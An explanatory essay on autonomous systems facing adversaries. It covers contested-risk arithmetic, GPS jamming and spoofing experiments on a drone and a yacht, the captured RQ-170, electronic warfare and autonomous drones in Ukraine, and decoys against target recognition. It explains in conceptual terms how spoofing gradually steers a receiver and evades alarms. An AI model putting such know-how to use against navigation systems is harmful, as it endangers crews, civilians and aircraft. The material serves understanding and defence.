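# Autonomous systems against a motivated opponent: deception, direct force and fratricide

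## How a contested environment differs from a benign one

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, carries out a task without step-by-step human direction. Examples include drones that search an area for vehicles, driverless taxis, missile defences and software that blocks suspicious payments. Engineers usually design and test these systems for a benign environment, which may be noisy, crowded or prone to accidents but contains nobody who wants the system to fail. In a contested environment, an opponent acts to deny, deceive, damage or misuse the system. A system with an excellent record in a benign environment can fail most of the time against an opponent, and that record may not reveal the weakness.

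The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, set out this problem in a study of autonomy. In November 2014 the Pentagon's Under Secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics had asked it to identify the scientific, engineering and policy obstacles to wider use of autonomy in every domain of warfare. The report is dated June 2016 and became public that August, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016). The Board's warning about opponents carries some extra weight because its main conclusion was that the Department of Defense should adopt autonomy faster.

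The Board explained its concern by comparing the armed forces with business. A company can often arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, for instance by laying out a warehouse around its robots, but many military missions take place in surroundings that the forces have no chance to map or simplify beforehand. A company can also automate the easy parts of a job and leave the hard parts to employees until the technology matures. In a contested area, there may be no way to have a person do what the machine cannot. Companies also rarely face an intelligent opponent trying to defeat their technology.

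The Defense Science Board itself named cyberspace as an exception to that last contrast, and its list of commercial successes includes two more. American card companies screened over 1,200 transactions a second and picked out fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds. Google's software for judging logins had cut the number of accounts that spammers took over by 99.5%. Both systems work against people who earn money by beating them. This is probably tolerable because the systems have low damage potential (the harm a failing system can do before a person can correct or stop it). A customer can fix a wrongly blocked payment with a phone call, but no one can undo the harm from a weapon that picks the wrong target.

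The Board wrote that in military operations an opponent may try to neutralise autonomous systems through "deception, direct force, or increased potential for collateral damage or fratricide". Deception gives the machine a false picture of the world. Direct force destroys, disables or captures it. Fratricide is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. An opponent who makes fratricide more likely, or puts civilians at greater risk, may deter a commander from using a machine that still works. The Board called the worst results "high-regret" outcomes. It did not formally define the term, which suggests a result so bad that those who deployed the system would wish they had not.

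### Where an opponent can act

The Defense Science Board sorted autonomous-system technology under four headings: Sense, Think/Decide, Act and Team. In a drone, the camera and satellite-navigation receiver take in signals. Software uses them to estimate where the drone is and what lies below it, then chooses what to do next. Motors, control surfaces and perhaps a weapon carry out the choice. "Team" covers links to people and other machines.

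Each step in this chain depends on the one before it. The decision software gets all its information about the world from the sensors, so a false input can lead to a wrong action even when every component works correctly. An opponent can also exploit the machine's decision rule, obstruct its movement, or cut it off from its operators. Some of these attacks require no technical skill. An earlier task-force report, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), pointed out that an enemy could shut down American drones by outbidding the United States for the commercial satellite capacity they relied on.

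How much a person can do about a wrong decision depends on the degree of human control. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve an action or intervene in time. American weapons policy made similar distinctions in Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, which the Defense Science Board summarised in its 2016 study. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only the specific targets that an operator has selected and authorised. Human-supervised autonomous weapons let the operator intervene and end an engagement, except during time-critical attacks on platforms or installations. Autonomous weapons select and engage targets without human intervention once activated.

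Labels such as "on the loop" describe a system's state at a given moment better than they describe the system itself. The 2012 task force of the Defense Science Board thought that fixed "levels of autonomy" hurt designers more than they helped, because the division of work between person and computer changes with the phase of the mission. An opponent can change it too. The Air Force was then flying drones by satellite from as far as 7,000 miles away. A supervisor at that distance is on the loop only while the link holds, and is out of the loop when it drops, whatever the designers called the system. For lost links, the task force suggested more autonomy on board, so that the vehicle could assess events and replan for itself. This is sensible engineering, but it removes the person at a moment when an opponent may well be interfering.

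An unbroken link does not guarantee control either. The 2016 Defense Science Board study described a long-standing problem with automation, in which a person busy with another task suddenly has to take over and cannot diagnose in time what the machine was dealing with.

Every autonomous system also has an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which its makers designed it to work and showed that it does. These conditions can include weather, lighting, speed and signal strength. The Defense Science Board wanted machines to recognise when they were leaving the envelope and to tell their human teammates. Some departures are easy to detect, such as a low battery or ice on a wing. Spoofing, the sending of a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine, is harder to detect because the machine's instruments may still show it well inside the envelope.

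In a benign environment, a system leaves its operating envelope through bad luck or bad planning. In a contested one, an opponent who knows the envelope's limits can push the system past them. The opponent can also search within the envelope for the rare conditions in which the system still fails. The arithmetic below concerns these failures within the envelope.

### Faults, accidents and attacks

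A fault is a defect or breakdown in the system itself, such as a worn bearing or a coding error. An accident is unintended harm, whether it came from a fault or from unlucky circumstances. An attack is a failure that somebody causes on purpose. The same coding error can lie behind both an accident and an attack, but how often it causes a failure depends on whether chance or an opponent triggers it.

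In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2001) distinguished "Murphy's computer", where reliable software has to run amid random errors and mistakes, from "Satan's computer", which security engineers have to program. He took the second phrase from Ross Anderson and Roger Needham.

A spare part can give less protection in a contested environment than in a benign one. If two sensors each fail in 1 of 1,000 missions, and the failures are independent, both will fail in about 1 of 1,000,000 missions. This calculation does not hold for an attack, because a trick that fools one sensor will probably also fool an identical sensor beside it and the sensors on every other machine of the same model.

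### Two measures of risk

Let s stand for a situation that the system may meet, p(s) for the probability that it arises in ordinary use, and L(s) for the expected loss when it does, in failures, money or lives. Adding up over all situations gives the expected loss in a benign setting:

Benign risk = Σ p(s) × L(s)

A terrible situation adds little to this sum if it is rare enough, so engineers can reasonably accept some known failures.

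An opponent changes the probabilities. Let A be the set of actions open to the opponent with the equipment, knowledge, access and time it has, and let p(s | a) be the probability of situation s when the opponent takes action a. The relevant quantity is now the largest expected loss that the opponent can bring about:

Contested risk = the maximum, over all actions a in A, of Σ p(s | a) × L(s)

If doing nothing is one of the opponent's available actions, contested risk can never be lower than benign risk. If the opponent could create any situation at will, contested risk would equal the loss in the worst situation, however rarely that situation arises by chance. Real opponents fall between these limits, so the result depends heavily on which actions the analyst includes in A. The formula also assumes that the opponent wants to do the most harm and chooses correctly. An opponent who has other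 aims or misjudges does less harm, so the result is an upper limit for a given set of actions.

If a system fails in 1 of 10,000 ordinary situations, and each mission counts as one situation, the expected number of failures over 1,000 missions is 0.1. If an opponent finds a situation in which the system always fails, and can create it in 30% of missions, the expected number rises to about 300, roughly 3,000 times as many, even though the system hasn't changed.

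The figures also affect where engineers should spend their effort. Halving the ordinary failure rate by fixing some other weakness prevents 0.05 failures per 1,000 benign missions, and the opponent still causes 300. Cutting the opponent's success rate from 30% to 3% prevents 270 failures, though the benign failure rate may not change.

The 30% is an illustrative assumption that depends on the opponent finding a situation in which the system fails, being present, creating that situation, and continuing to create it after the defender notices. A defender who can diagnose and repair the weakness after ten failures will not suffer 300, provided the failures happen one at a time. If an opponent exploits the weakness across a whole fleet on the same day, the repair comes too late.

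### Why an opponent is not one more hazard

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that analysts can go badly wrong if they avoid the second formula by estimating the probability of each attack, as they would for a storm, and putting those probabilities into the ordinary sum. Unlike an earthquake or a tornado, which strikes at random, an attacker chooses based on what he learns, which may include the defender's own estimates. Suppose that experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might make it wrong by choosing the middle one, avoiding the top two because the defender has prepared for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work.

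A worked example from Brown and Cox shows that keeping the estimates secret does not remove the difficulty. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills 1 million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, reducing the toll there to 100,000, or split it between the two, reducing the toll at either to 200,000. On the conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B because it is more likely to succeed, so the defender should spend the whole budget on B's target.

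But suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and goes ahead. With probability 0.4 he learns that it will not, and turns to A, which then succeeds 30% of the time. Guarding only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Brown and Cox also considered an attacker who can research both plans and takes A if both would work. Their probabilities lead to these expected deaths:

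| Defence | Attacker learns nothing decisive | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding B alone is the best choice if the attacker learns nothing that would change his mind. A defender who does not know what the attacker can learn does better to find the largest expected loss in each row and pick the row where it is smallest. That loss is 612,000 for guarding A, 342,000 for guarding B and 144,000 for splitting, so this defender would split. Brown and Cox recommended this rule of minimising the maximum expected loss over all the probabilities that fit what the defender knows.

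The third column is often the realistic one for an autonomous system, because anyone who can buy or capture a copy can test several ways of defeating it before using any of them.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reached a compatible result in *Nature plays with dice* on how to divide a limited budget among sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money where it yields the greatest benefit. Against what they called an "adverse interested party", it is to spread the money so as to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable site or sites. The common practice of dividing the budget in proportion to risk was optimal in neither case. For engineering, this suggests fixing the most common failures first in a benign setting, and in a contested one starting with the worst failures an opponent can trigger, however rarely they occur by themselves.

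A defender who always plans for the worst case may spend heavily against attacks that nobody would mount. In the first column of the table, where the attacker has learned nothing, splitting the defence leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B. Brown and Cox still wanted analysts to model what an attacker may find out, and to plan for the worst case only across the range of probabilities that this leaves open. If that range shrinks to a single set of probabilities, their rule becomes the same as minimising ordinary expected loss.

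### What clean tests can establish

Suppose a manufacturer runs 30,000 test missions in a benign setting and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30,000, or approximately e^(−30,000p). That chance falls to about 5% when 30,000p is 3, so the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

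The inference is valid only if the tests are independent draws from the same mix of situations that the system will meet later, and an opponent deliberately changes that mix. Suppose a vision system fails whenever a certain pattern lies on the road, and the pattern never occurs by chance. The system will pass 30,000 benign tests, or 30 million, and then fail on every mission where somebody has laid the pattern down. The manufacturer's tests include no trials against an opponent, so the upper limit on the opponent's success rate remains 100%.

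The same arithmetic can help the opponent. If a system fails in 1 of 10,000 situations, an opponent who has a copy or a good simulation of it and tries 30,000 random situations has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. An opponent who understands how the system works should need fewer attempts than a random search. However, many of the failures he finds will be useless to him because he cannot reproduce the situations in the field.

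Trials against an opponent count as evidence, but they are expensive and few. If a system completes ten missions without a failure against a capable adversary, the exact version of the formula puts the adversary's success rate below about 26%, and only for the methods he tried. The Defense Science Board recommended simulating thousands of random but realistic scenarios. Random scenarios alone measure only the risk in a benign environment, however many are run. The Board also wanted testers to include jamming, cyber attacks and other conditions an adversary would create, and red teams (independent groups that attack a design as an opponent would) to work in all phases of development.

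### Systems that now face an opponent

In 2016 the Defense Science Board wrote that fielded autonomous systems "do not yet face a motivated adversary attempting to defeat normal operations". Its 2012 task force had likewise found that all experience with unmanned systems came from benign threat environments with unchallenged air superiority, though the co-chairs wrote "most" in their covering letter. The 2012 report also includes a photograph of a cement block that somebody had dropped in front of a culvert to keep bomb-disposal robots out. Such robots worked mainly by remote control, so the photograph does not strictly contradict the 2016 claim about autonomous systems, but it shows that people had begun to adapt to the machines.

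The remark no longer holds for reconnaissance and attack drones, loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target) or uncrewed boats. Outside the armed forces, it no longer holds for driverless taxis or for the satellite navigation that airliners and merchant ships rely on.

Military planners now treat opposition as the normal case. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advised US forces to assume that most future operations will take place in contested environments, where jamming (drowning a signal in noise so that a receiver cannot use it), cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons leave them with poor connections or none. This reverses the assumption under which many older systems entered service. The advice is a judgement about what to prepare for and is not based on a count of attacks, and the defence contractor Leidos was among the companies that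 supported the work.

The United States has also prepared to defeat other countries' autonomous systems. The 2016 Defense Science Board study recommended a permanent community to develop and test ways of doing so, and suggested deceiving machines that follow fixed rules and overloading the processors of drone swarms. The Board expected defensive and offensive work to inform each other, since a weakness that a red team finds in an American system may also exist in an opponent's. Armistead (2020), in *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary*, reported that by October 2020 a Board task force on "counter autonomy" had published an executive summary.

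## Jamming and spoofing of navigation and communications

Most drones, ships and guided weapons use satellite signals to find their position, and many also depend on a radio link to an operator. An opponent can attack either signal from a distance, without breaking into the machine's software. Spoofing often goes unnoticed, whereas jamming is usually obvious because the signal disappears.

### How a receiver computes its position

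The satellites of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) orbit about 20,200 km up. Each broadcasts a coded signal that gives the time of transmission and the satellite's location. A receiver measures the signal's travel time and multiplies it by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. But the receiver's clock is cheap and slightly wrong, and an error of one microsecond shifts every distance by 300 m. The receiver therefore has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, and needs signals from at least four satellites to solve for them.

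For satellite i at a known position sᵢ, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c × b + eᵢ

where x is the receiver's position, b its clock error, c the speed of light and eᵢ a small error from the atmosphere and noise. The receiver looks for the x and b that fit all the measurements best. With five or more satellites it has measurements to spare, so a single faulty satellite shows up as a poor fit. Aircraft receivers use this check to warn pilots of faults.

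A navigation satellite's signal is very weak when it reaches the ground, because received power falls with the square of distance. A jammer 10 km away is about 2,000 times closer than the satellite, so it needs about one four-millionth of the satellite's power for its signal to arrive equally strong. Receivers can detect the satellite's signal beneath stronger noise, which raises the power a jammer needs, and hills can block the jammer, but its advantage is still very large.

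### How a false signal moves the answer

Bhatti and Humphreys explained in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civil GPS signals are easy to counterfeit because they have no encryption or authentication, their format is public, and most of their data is predictable. Military GPS signals, by contrast, are designed to be unpredictable.

A crude counterfeit satellite signal makes the receiver's calculated position jump, and good software may reject the jump. A subtler one starts in step with the genuine signal, so the position does not change at first. Once the counterfeit is somewhat stronger than the genuine signal, the receiver follows it, and the attacker can gradually shift its timing. If the attacker imitates every satellite's signal as it would arrive at a single false position, all the measurements fit that position, and the receiver's check for a faulty satellite raises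 no alarm.

An autopilot turns this false position into real movement. Suppose that spoofing adds an offset d to the true position. The autopilot steers until the reported position matches the commanded one:

x(true) + d = x(commanded), so x(true) = x(commanded) − d

The machine moves in the opposite direction to the false drift. Its receiver, autopilot and motors are all working correctly.

### Taking over a drone and a yacht

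On 19 June 2012 a University of Texas team tried this on a flying drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*, 2012). The team used its own unmodified Hornet Mini, a drone about five feet long and ten pounds, similar to those that police forces flew. It combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

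A ground controller told the drone to hover at about 60 feet. The spoofer, on a hilltop about 620 m away, immediately captured the drone's GPS receiver and made it report a false movement. The drone flew the other way to compensate, and a safety pilot stood by to stop it drifting out of control.

The drone's designers had made it ignore GPS height and measure height with the altimeter alone. But the navigation software still used vertical speed from GPS to predict height between altimeter readings. As a result, a false GPS signal indicating a climb made the drone descend sharply in the last three demonstrations. A backup sensor gives limited protection if the false signal can still enter the calculation by another route.

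Shepard and colleagues claimed only short-term control in three dimensions. To steer a drone precisely, the attacker must constantly know its true position to within metres, predict how its autopilot will respond and estimate its destination. Making it crash is much easier. The team estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch with a year of dedicated work, and that cheaper equipment could still confuse a commercial drone. Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012) put the cost of the team's device at under $1,000 and the spoofing distance at about a kilometre, somewhat further than the team's own figure.

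In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys misled the crew of the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. They were aboard by invitation and transmitted false signals from the upper deck towards the ship's GPS antennas. The captain tried to keep the displayed position within 200 m of the planned route. The false signals made the ship appear to drift sideways, as if in an ocean current, and each correction took it further from that route.

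The drift began at 0.5 m/s, which moves a ship 200 m off course in about seven minutes. It then rose to 2 m/s until the error reached 700 m, after which the yacht sailed parallel to its intended track. According to UT Austin, where the team worked, the spoofing set off none of the navigation equipment alarms that jamming would have triggered.

Bhatti and Humphreys also built a detector and ran it afterwards on the recorded data. It compared the GPS position with dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's heading and speed. The interval between comparisons is hard to choose, because a slow false drift looks like ordinary current and wind over a short interval, but the attacker may finish before the next check if the interval is long. For the 200 m corridor, the best interval was about 250 seconds, and even then a worst-case attack had about a 90% chance of pushing the ship out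 of the corridor undetected.

The detector missed the slow stage of the attack. It caught the fast stage before the error reached 700 m in four of the five timings tested. In a calculation for more open water, where the ship could be 3 km off course before it was in danger, the risk of missing the worst attack was still about 67%. The risk was close to zero only when the ship had about 7 km of room. A captain can therefore rely on this check much more far from land than when entering a harbour.

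Both experiments show that the attack is feasible, but neither measures how often a hostile attacker would succeed. The researchers had permission, knew where their target was, and nobody tried to stop them. In the yacht experiment, they could also read the yacht's true position from an antenna on board.

The ship's spare GPS unit would have received the same false signals. Bhatti and Humphreys compared their test with the grounding of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* in 1995. Its antenna cable had come loose, and the navigation system switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. The liner was 31 km off track when it ran aground near Nantucket. Afterwards, manufacturers made the loss of satellite signals more obvious, and a second GPS unit became standard. These changes help when a cable comes loose, but a lost-signal warning would not detect spoofing, because a spoofed ship still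 receives signals.

### The captured RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran obtained an almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American surveillance drone that the CIA was using. In *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, published by The Christian Science Monitor, an anonymous Iranian engineer said that Iranian specialists first cut the drone's communications. *More on the Captured U.S. Drone* (Schneier, 2011) reproduces his explanation that noise on the link forced the drone into autopilot, where "the bird loses its brain". False GPS coordinates then supposedly led it to land in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan.

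American specialists doubted this. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the beast*, they thought the technical hurdles could be overcome, but probably not by Iran. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith also doubted the story and cited an unnamed American official who had called it "ludicrous".

The strongest technical objection to the Iranian claims is that the drone should have been using encrypted military GPS, which is extremely difficult to counterfeit. Shepard and colleagues called the claims highly questionable for this reason. They also described a method some experts had suggested, in which an attacker jams the military signal so that the drone's software falls back on civil GPS, then spoofs the civil signal. This would work only if the RQ-170 had such a fallback, which the engineer's account does not establish.

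The drone was certainly captured, but it is unclear how. The slight damage to the undercarriage suggests a rough landing, which either a malfunction or a hijacking could have caused. The Texas experiment six months later does not settle the question, because its target used civil signals. The incident is weak evidence that anyone has hijacked a military drone by spoofing, though it showed designers why falling back to an unprotected signal could be dangerous.

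### Precision weapons and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides much better evidence that jamming can defeat equipment in combat, though most of the figures come from officials, analysts and manufacturers, not from controlled trials.

The American Excalibur artillery shell uses GPS and inertial sensors to steer towards its target. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur was 70% effective when Ukraine first used it and 6% effective six weeks later, after Russian forces adapted their electronic warfare. If these percentages are hit rates, Ukraine went from needing about 1.4 shells per hit to about 17. Patt's testimony does not separate jamming from other causes of misses, so the exact effect of jamming is uncertain. The speed of the fall matters because most weapons programmes take far longer than six weeks to approve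 a change.

Small Western drones had similar trouble. In 2022 the US Army chose a reconnaissance drone from Skydio, an American manufacturer, for production. Two years later its chief executive, Adam Bry, acknowledged that the drones Skydio had sent to Ukraine had not been very successful at the front, and that American drones in general had a poor reputation there. Russian electronic warfare was a large part of the problem. This does not necessarily mean the Army chose carelessly, because a drone can meet a demanding buyer's requirements and still not work reliably under the jamming on a particular front.

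Electronic warfare can also send a weapon somewhere that neither side intended. Around 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025. Belarus said that jamming had thrown drones off course, while Polish leaders denied that the incursion was an accident. Better air defence would not resolve such a dispute, because a diverted drone can follow the same path as one sent deliberately. Jamming can therefore endanger a neighbouring country and also give an attacker a plausible excuse.

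### Protecting navigation

An antenna array can reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. In principle, an array with n elements can block n − 1 directions, so several jammers spread around a target can exceed its limit. Blocking a direction may also block signals from genuine satellites. Arrays can also help against spoofing, because real signals arrive from across the sky while a single spoofer's signals all come from one place. Bhatti and Humphreys thought a two-antenna version especially promising for ships, which have room for it. The extra size and cost are harder to accept on a small drone.

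A receiver can also check the signal for signs of interference. A power meter will detect a strong jammer, but it may miss a counterfeit signal only slightly stronger than the real one. Software can examine the signal for distortion where the real and counterfeit versions overlap, but reflections from buildings or the ground cause similar distortion, particularly when the receiver is moving.

Authentication makes navigation signals harder to counterfeit because the satellite operator adds a cryptographic signature that a receiver can verify and an attacker cannot forge. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues reported that proposals to authenticate civil GPS signals had no dedicated funding and would leave five minutes between checks of each signal. At the yacht's slow rate of drift, a ship could move 150 m off course in that time. Europe's Galileo system began offering an operational authentication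 service to civil users in July 2025. Only receivers that support the service benefit from it, and a signature cannot stop jamming. An attacker can also record genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a delay, so the receiver still needs to check their timing.

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. It estimates movement by adding up measured accelerations, which also adds up the errors. If an accelerometer has a constant error a, the error in position after time t is roughly

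Position error = ½ × a × t²

An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces 18 m of position error after one minute and 1,800 m after ten. Better sensors reduce this drift but cost more and sometimes weigh more. Inertial navigation is therefore useful for crossing a short jammed area, but much less useful for a long flight on cheap sensors.

A vehicle can correct the accumulated error by matching camera images of the ground below with stored images. Darkness, cloud, snow, open water and changes to the landscape from shelling can all prevent a match. Ships could similarly compare depth soundings with a map of the seabed. Bhatti and Humphreys cited work suggesting that maps with 20 m resolution might give positions accurate to about 10 m, if the seabed's depth varies enough to provide a match.

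Local beacons are another possible substitute for satellites, but an opponent can falsify them too. Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025), in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*, modelled a robot that navigates by coloured beacons. A defender with a limited budget swaps the colours to send the robot to a decoy goal. The researchers proved that finding the best swaps is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. This difficulty gives the robot only limited protection, because they also formulated the problem for standard optimisation software. The defender in their model must know how the robot chooses its actions.

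Combining several of these methods is sensible if the machine can continue safely once it detects spoofing. Shepard and colleagues recommended more narrowly that regulators require spoof-resistant navigation on civil drones over 18 pounds in non-recreational use. A system would pass if it withstood or detected each of four standard attacks in a laboratory. The Hornet Mini they had just captured weighed about 10 pounds, so their rule would not have covered it. The tests would be a considerable improvement on having none, but a fixed set of attacks is easier to prepare for than an opponent who can change methods.

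### Training a drone to act on a false position

The methods above are meant to recover the true position or at least detect a false one. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) instead describes an attempt to train a drone to behave well even when it is given a false position. The study was done entirely in simulation. The drone had to reach a destination while avoiding other moving aircraft, and it was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives numerical rewards or penalties.

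The attack changed the drone's estimate of its own position and did not require access to the drone's software. The drone used this estimate to calculate its distance from its destination and from surrounding aircraft, so both distances were wrong.

Training began with a policy (the learned rule that turns observations into actions) that had already practised against a program disturbing its actions. The researchers then altered its observations on purpose, making the alterations stronger in steps. At each step they tried to keep one statistic stable, the temporal-difference error:

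Error = reward now + discounted value expected next − value expected before

The researchers measured how far events differed from what the software predicted. They compared the whole distribution of these errors from one step to the next and penalised large changes, aiming to keep the drone's judgement of good and bad situations steady as its observations got worse. The extra training took 2.35 hours on a desktop computer and added no computation in flight.

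They tested the result against two kinds of spoofing that the training had not included, over 100 episodes:

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Result after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Added a constant error to the drone's position | About 99–100% of missions succeeded, against 20–24% for the best existing robust method |
| Obstacle-luring | Made the drone appear farther from a nearby obstacle than it was | Median mission took up to about 22% fewer steps than with the best existing robust method |

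These are large gains, but "success" in the fixed attack means only that the drone arrived within 500 steps, not that it avoided collisions. The obstacle-luring attack is more relevant to safety. It could add up to 8 m to the apparent clearance, so a drone 10 m from an obstacle might calculate a distance of 18 m. Most of the policies still reached their destination under this attack, and the adapted policy had the smallest difference between apparent and true clearance.

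A policy with no special training did better under fixed spoofing than several policies designed to be robust. Panda and colleagues concluded that resistance to the disturbances used in training may not carry over to a different attack. This caution applies to their own method too.

The headline figure also warrants caution. The researchers compared how well versions from several stages of training avoided conflicts under a spoofing attack and chose the best, so the final tests may not have been wholly independent of that choice. The false offset in that comparison was only 0.05 units, on a route of about 13 units. They did not repeat the training from independent starting points, and they acknowledged that their conclusions are limited to their simulator and the attacks they tried.

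A companion study, *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), tested software that switches among policies during an attack meant to hijack the drone. In simulation, a drone using this software stayed closer to its intended path than drones using the alternatives, which overcorrected. Neither result shows how a real drone would perform when the opponent can study the adapted policy and design an attack against it.

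### Losing the control link

A remotely supervised machine usually needs a two-way link to receive commands from its operator and send back video and information about its condition. The operator cannot correct a mistake if commands cannot get through, and if only the video is lost, the operator can still send commands but has little idea what they will do.

The jammer again has an advantage when it is closer to the drone than the operator is. If the operator is 10 km from the drone and the jammer is 1 km from it, the jammer's signal can arrive equally strong with about one hundredth of the operator's power. Changing frequency rapidly and using directional antennas make the link harder to jam. Neither gives complete protection, because an opponent can jam a wider band or move closer, and a directional antenna must stay pointed at a moving drone.

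A drone that loses its link follows a rule set in advance, such as hovering, landing, flying home or continuing the mission. An opponent who knows the rule may be able to exploit it. Flying home requires navigation, which the opponent may also be jamming.

Drones on both sides in Ukraine now carry a reel of optical fibre that unwinds behind them in flight. The operator's commands and the drone's video travel through the fibre, so a radio jammer cannot interrupt them. The drone also has no radio control signal for an enemy to locate. But the reel adds weight, the drone cannot fly farther than the length of the fibre, and the fibre can snag or break. Fibre control therefore suits short attacks with one operator per drone better than long patrols or large groups of drones.

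With onboard terminal guidance, the operator chooses a target on the video, and software follows its image and steers the drone towards it. The drone no longer needs the link during the last part of its flight, when it is often low and close to the enemy's jammers. Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology at the University of Notre Dame, described one Ukrainian module in Salon. It guides a drone over the final 500 m, which takes about 17 seconds at 30 m/s. In November 2025 the operator of a Ukrainian drone selected a target, probably a Russian tank, and the drone completed the attack after losing contact with the operator.

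A terminal guidance system that needs an operator to choose a target at 500 m is of little use if jamming breaks the link 2 km away. The software can also lose track of the target behind smoke or mistake another object for it. Once the link is lost, the operator cannot call off the attack if a civilian appears.

These limits are a strong reason to automate more of the task. A drone that navigates by itself can fly beyond the jammed area, and if it also chooses its own target, it doesn't need an operator there. Salon reported that Russia had apparently fielded such a drone, the V2U, by early 2025. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer in recovered examples, and later variants had no external communications equipment to suggest that an operator controlled them. In July 2026 Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had also used a drone in occupied Crimea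 that selected targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it.

The evidence does not yet show that autonomous drones dominate the war. McAuliffe found no reliable count, but judged that drones with any AI functions were a small percentage of the millions the two sides had used. Hardware recovered from a wreck can show what a drone was equipped to do, but usually not whether it chose a particular target by itself. Reports of an earlier "fully autonomous" Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut are similarly doubtful because someone may have programmed the targets beforehand.

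Jamming also makes rules about human control harder to apply. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. Russian officials put more weight on being able to change a system's limits or switch it off. If a drone has no working link, people can't do any of this during the flight, although they can still restrict its area, targets and flight time before launch. Daniels warned that the technology is advancing faster than the authority, testing and training needed to use it, and recommended testing these systems in battlefield conditions that their training didn't include.

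## Decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns against target recognition

Automatic target recognition software searches the output of a camera, radar or radio receiver for objects of military interest and labels them. A drone that has lost its control link needs it to complete an attack, and air defences need it when more drones arrive than people can examine. An opponent can defeat the software without access to it by changing what is in front of the sensor.

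### From sensor to action

A sensor turns light, heat or radar echoes into numbers. Software condenses these into features, measurements that help distinguish one kind of object from another, such as length, speed or the position of a hot engine. Engineers choose the features in older systems, but a neural network, the type of model behind most modern image recognition, learns them from thousands of labelled examples. The engineers may not know which features the network relies on.

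The software then combines the features into a score for each of its labels, such as "tank" or "truck". If a score passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm. An analyst may then look at the image, a second sensor may turn towards the object, or a weapon may launch. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer targets but raises more false alarms.

An opponent who hides a real target, with netting or smoke for example, tries to keep its recognition score below the threshold. A decoy is a cheap object or emission that imitates a valuable target or a real threat, and it works by scoring above the threshold. The opponent can also leave an object in plain view and change how it is classified, which changes the response. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* describes mock-ups of the R-60 missile on Russian attack drones. Serhii Beskrestnov,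 an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said the aim was to intimidate Ukrainian aviation and draw interceptor units towards the drone. The defenders can already see the drone, but the mock-up makes it look like a more important target.

A defender who shoots down a decoy can learn from the wreckage. If a real target stays hidden, the defender may never find out that the system has failed.

### Decoys from Kosovo to Ukraine

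Decoys fooled human observers long before target recognition was automated. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks and guns made of materials such as wood and plastic sheeting. That September, NATO revised its count to 93 tanks hit, but Newsweek reported the next year that US Air Force investigators had found only 14 wrecked tanks. Decoys probably do not explain the whole gap, because the Yugoslav army had time to remove wrecks and two pilots could claim the same tank. The pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet for safety, and from that height a dummy needs to copy little more than a tank's outline.

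Russia now uses decoys on a much larger scale against Ukraine's air defences. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed models, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, which have flown alongside armed Shahed drones since 2024. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which focuses radar waves and reflects them back to the radar, giving a small drone as strong an echo as a larger one.

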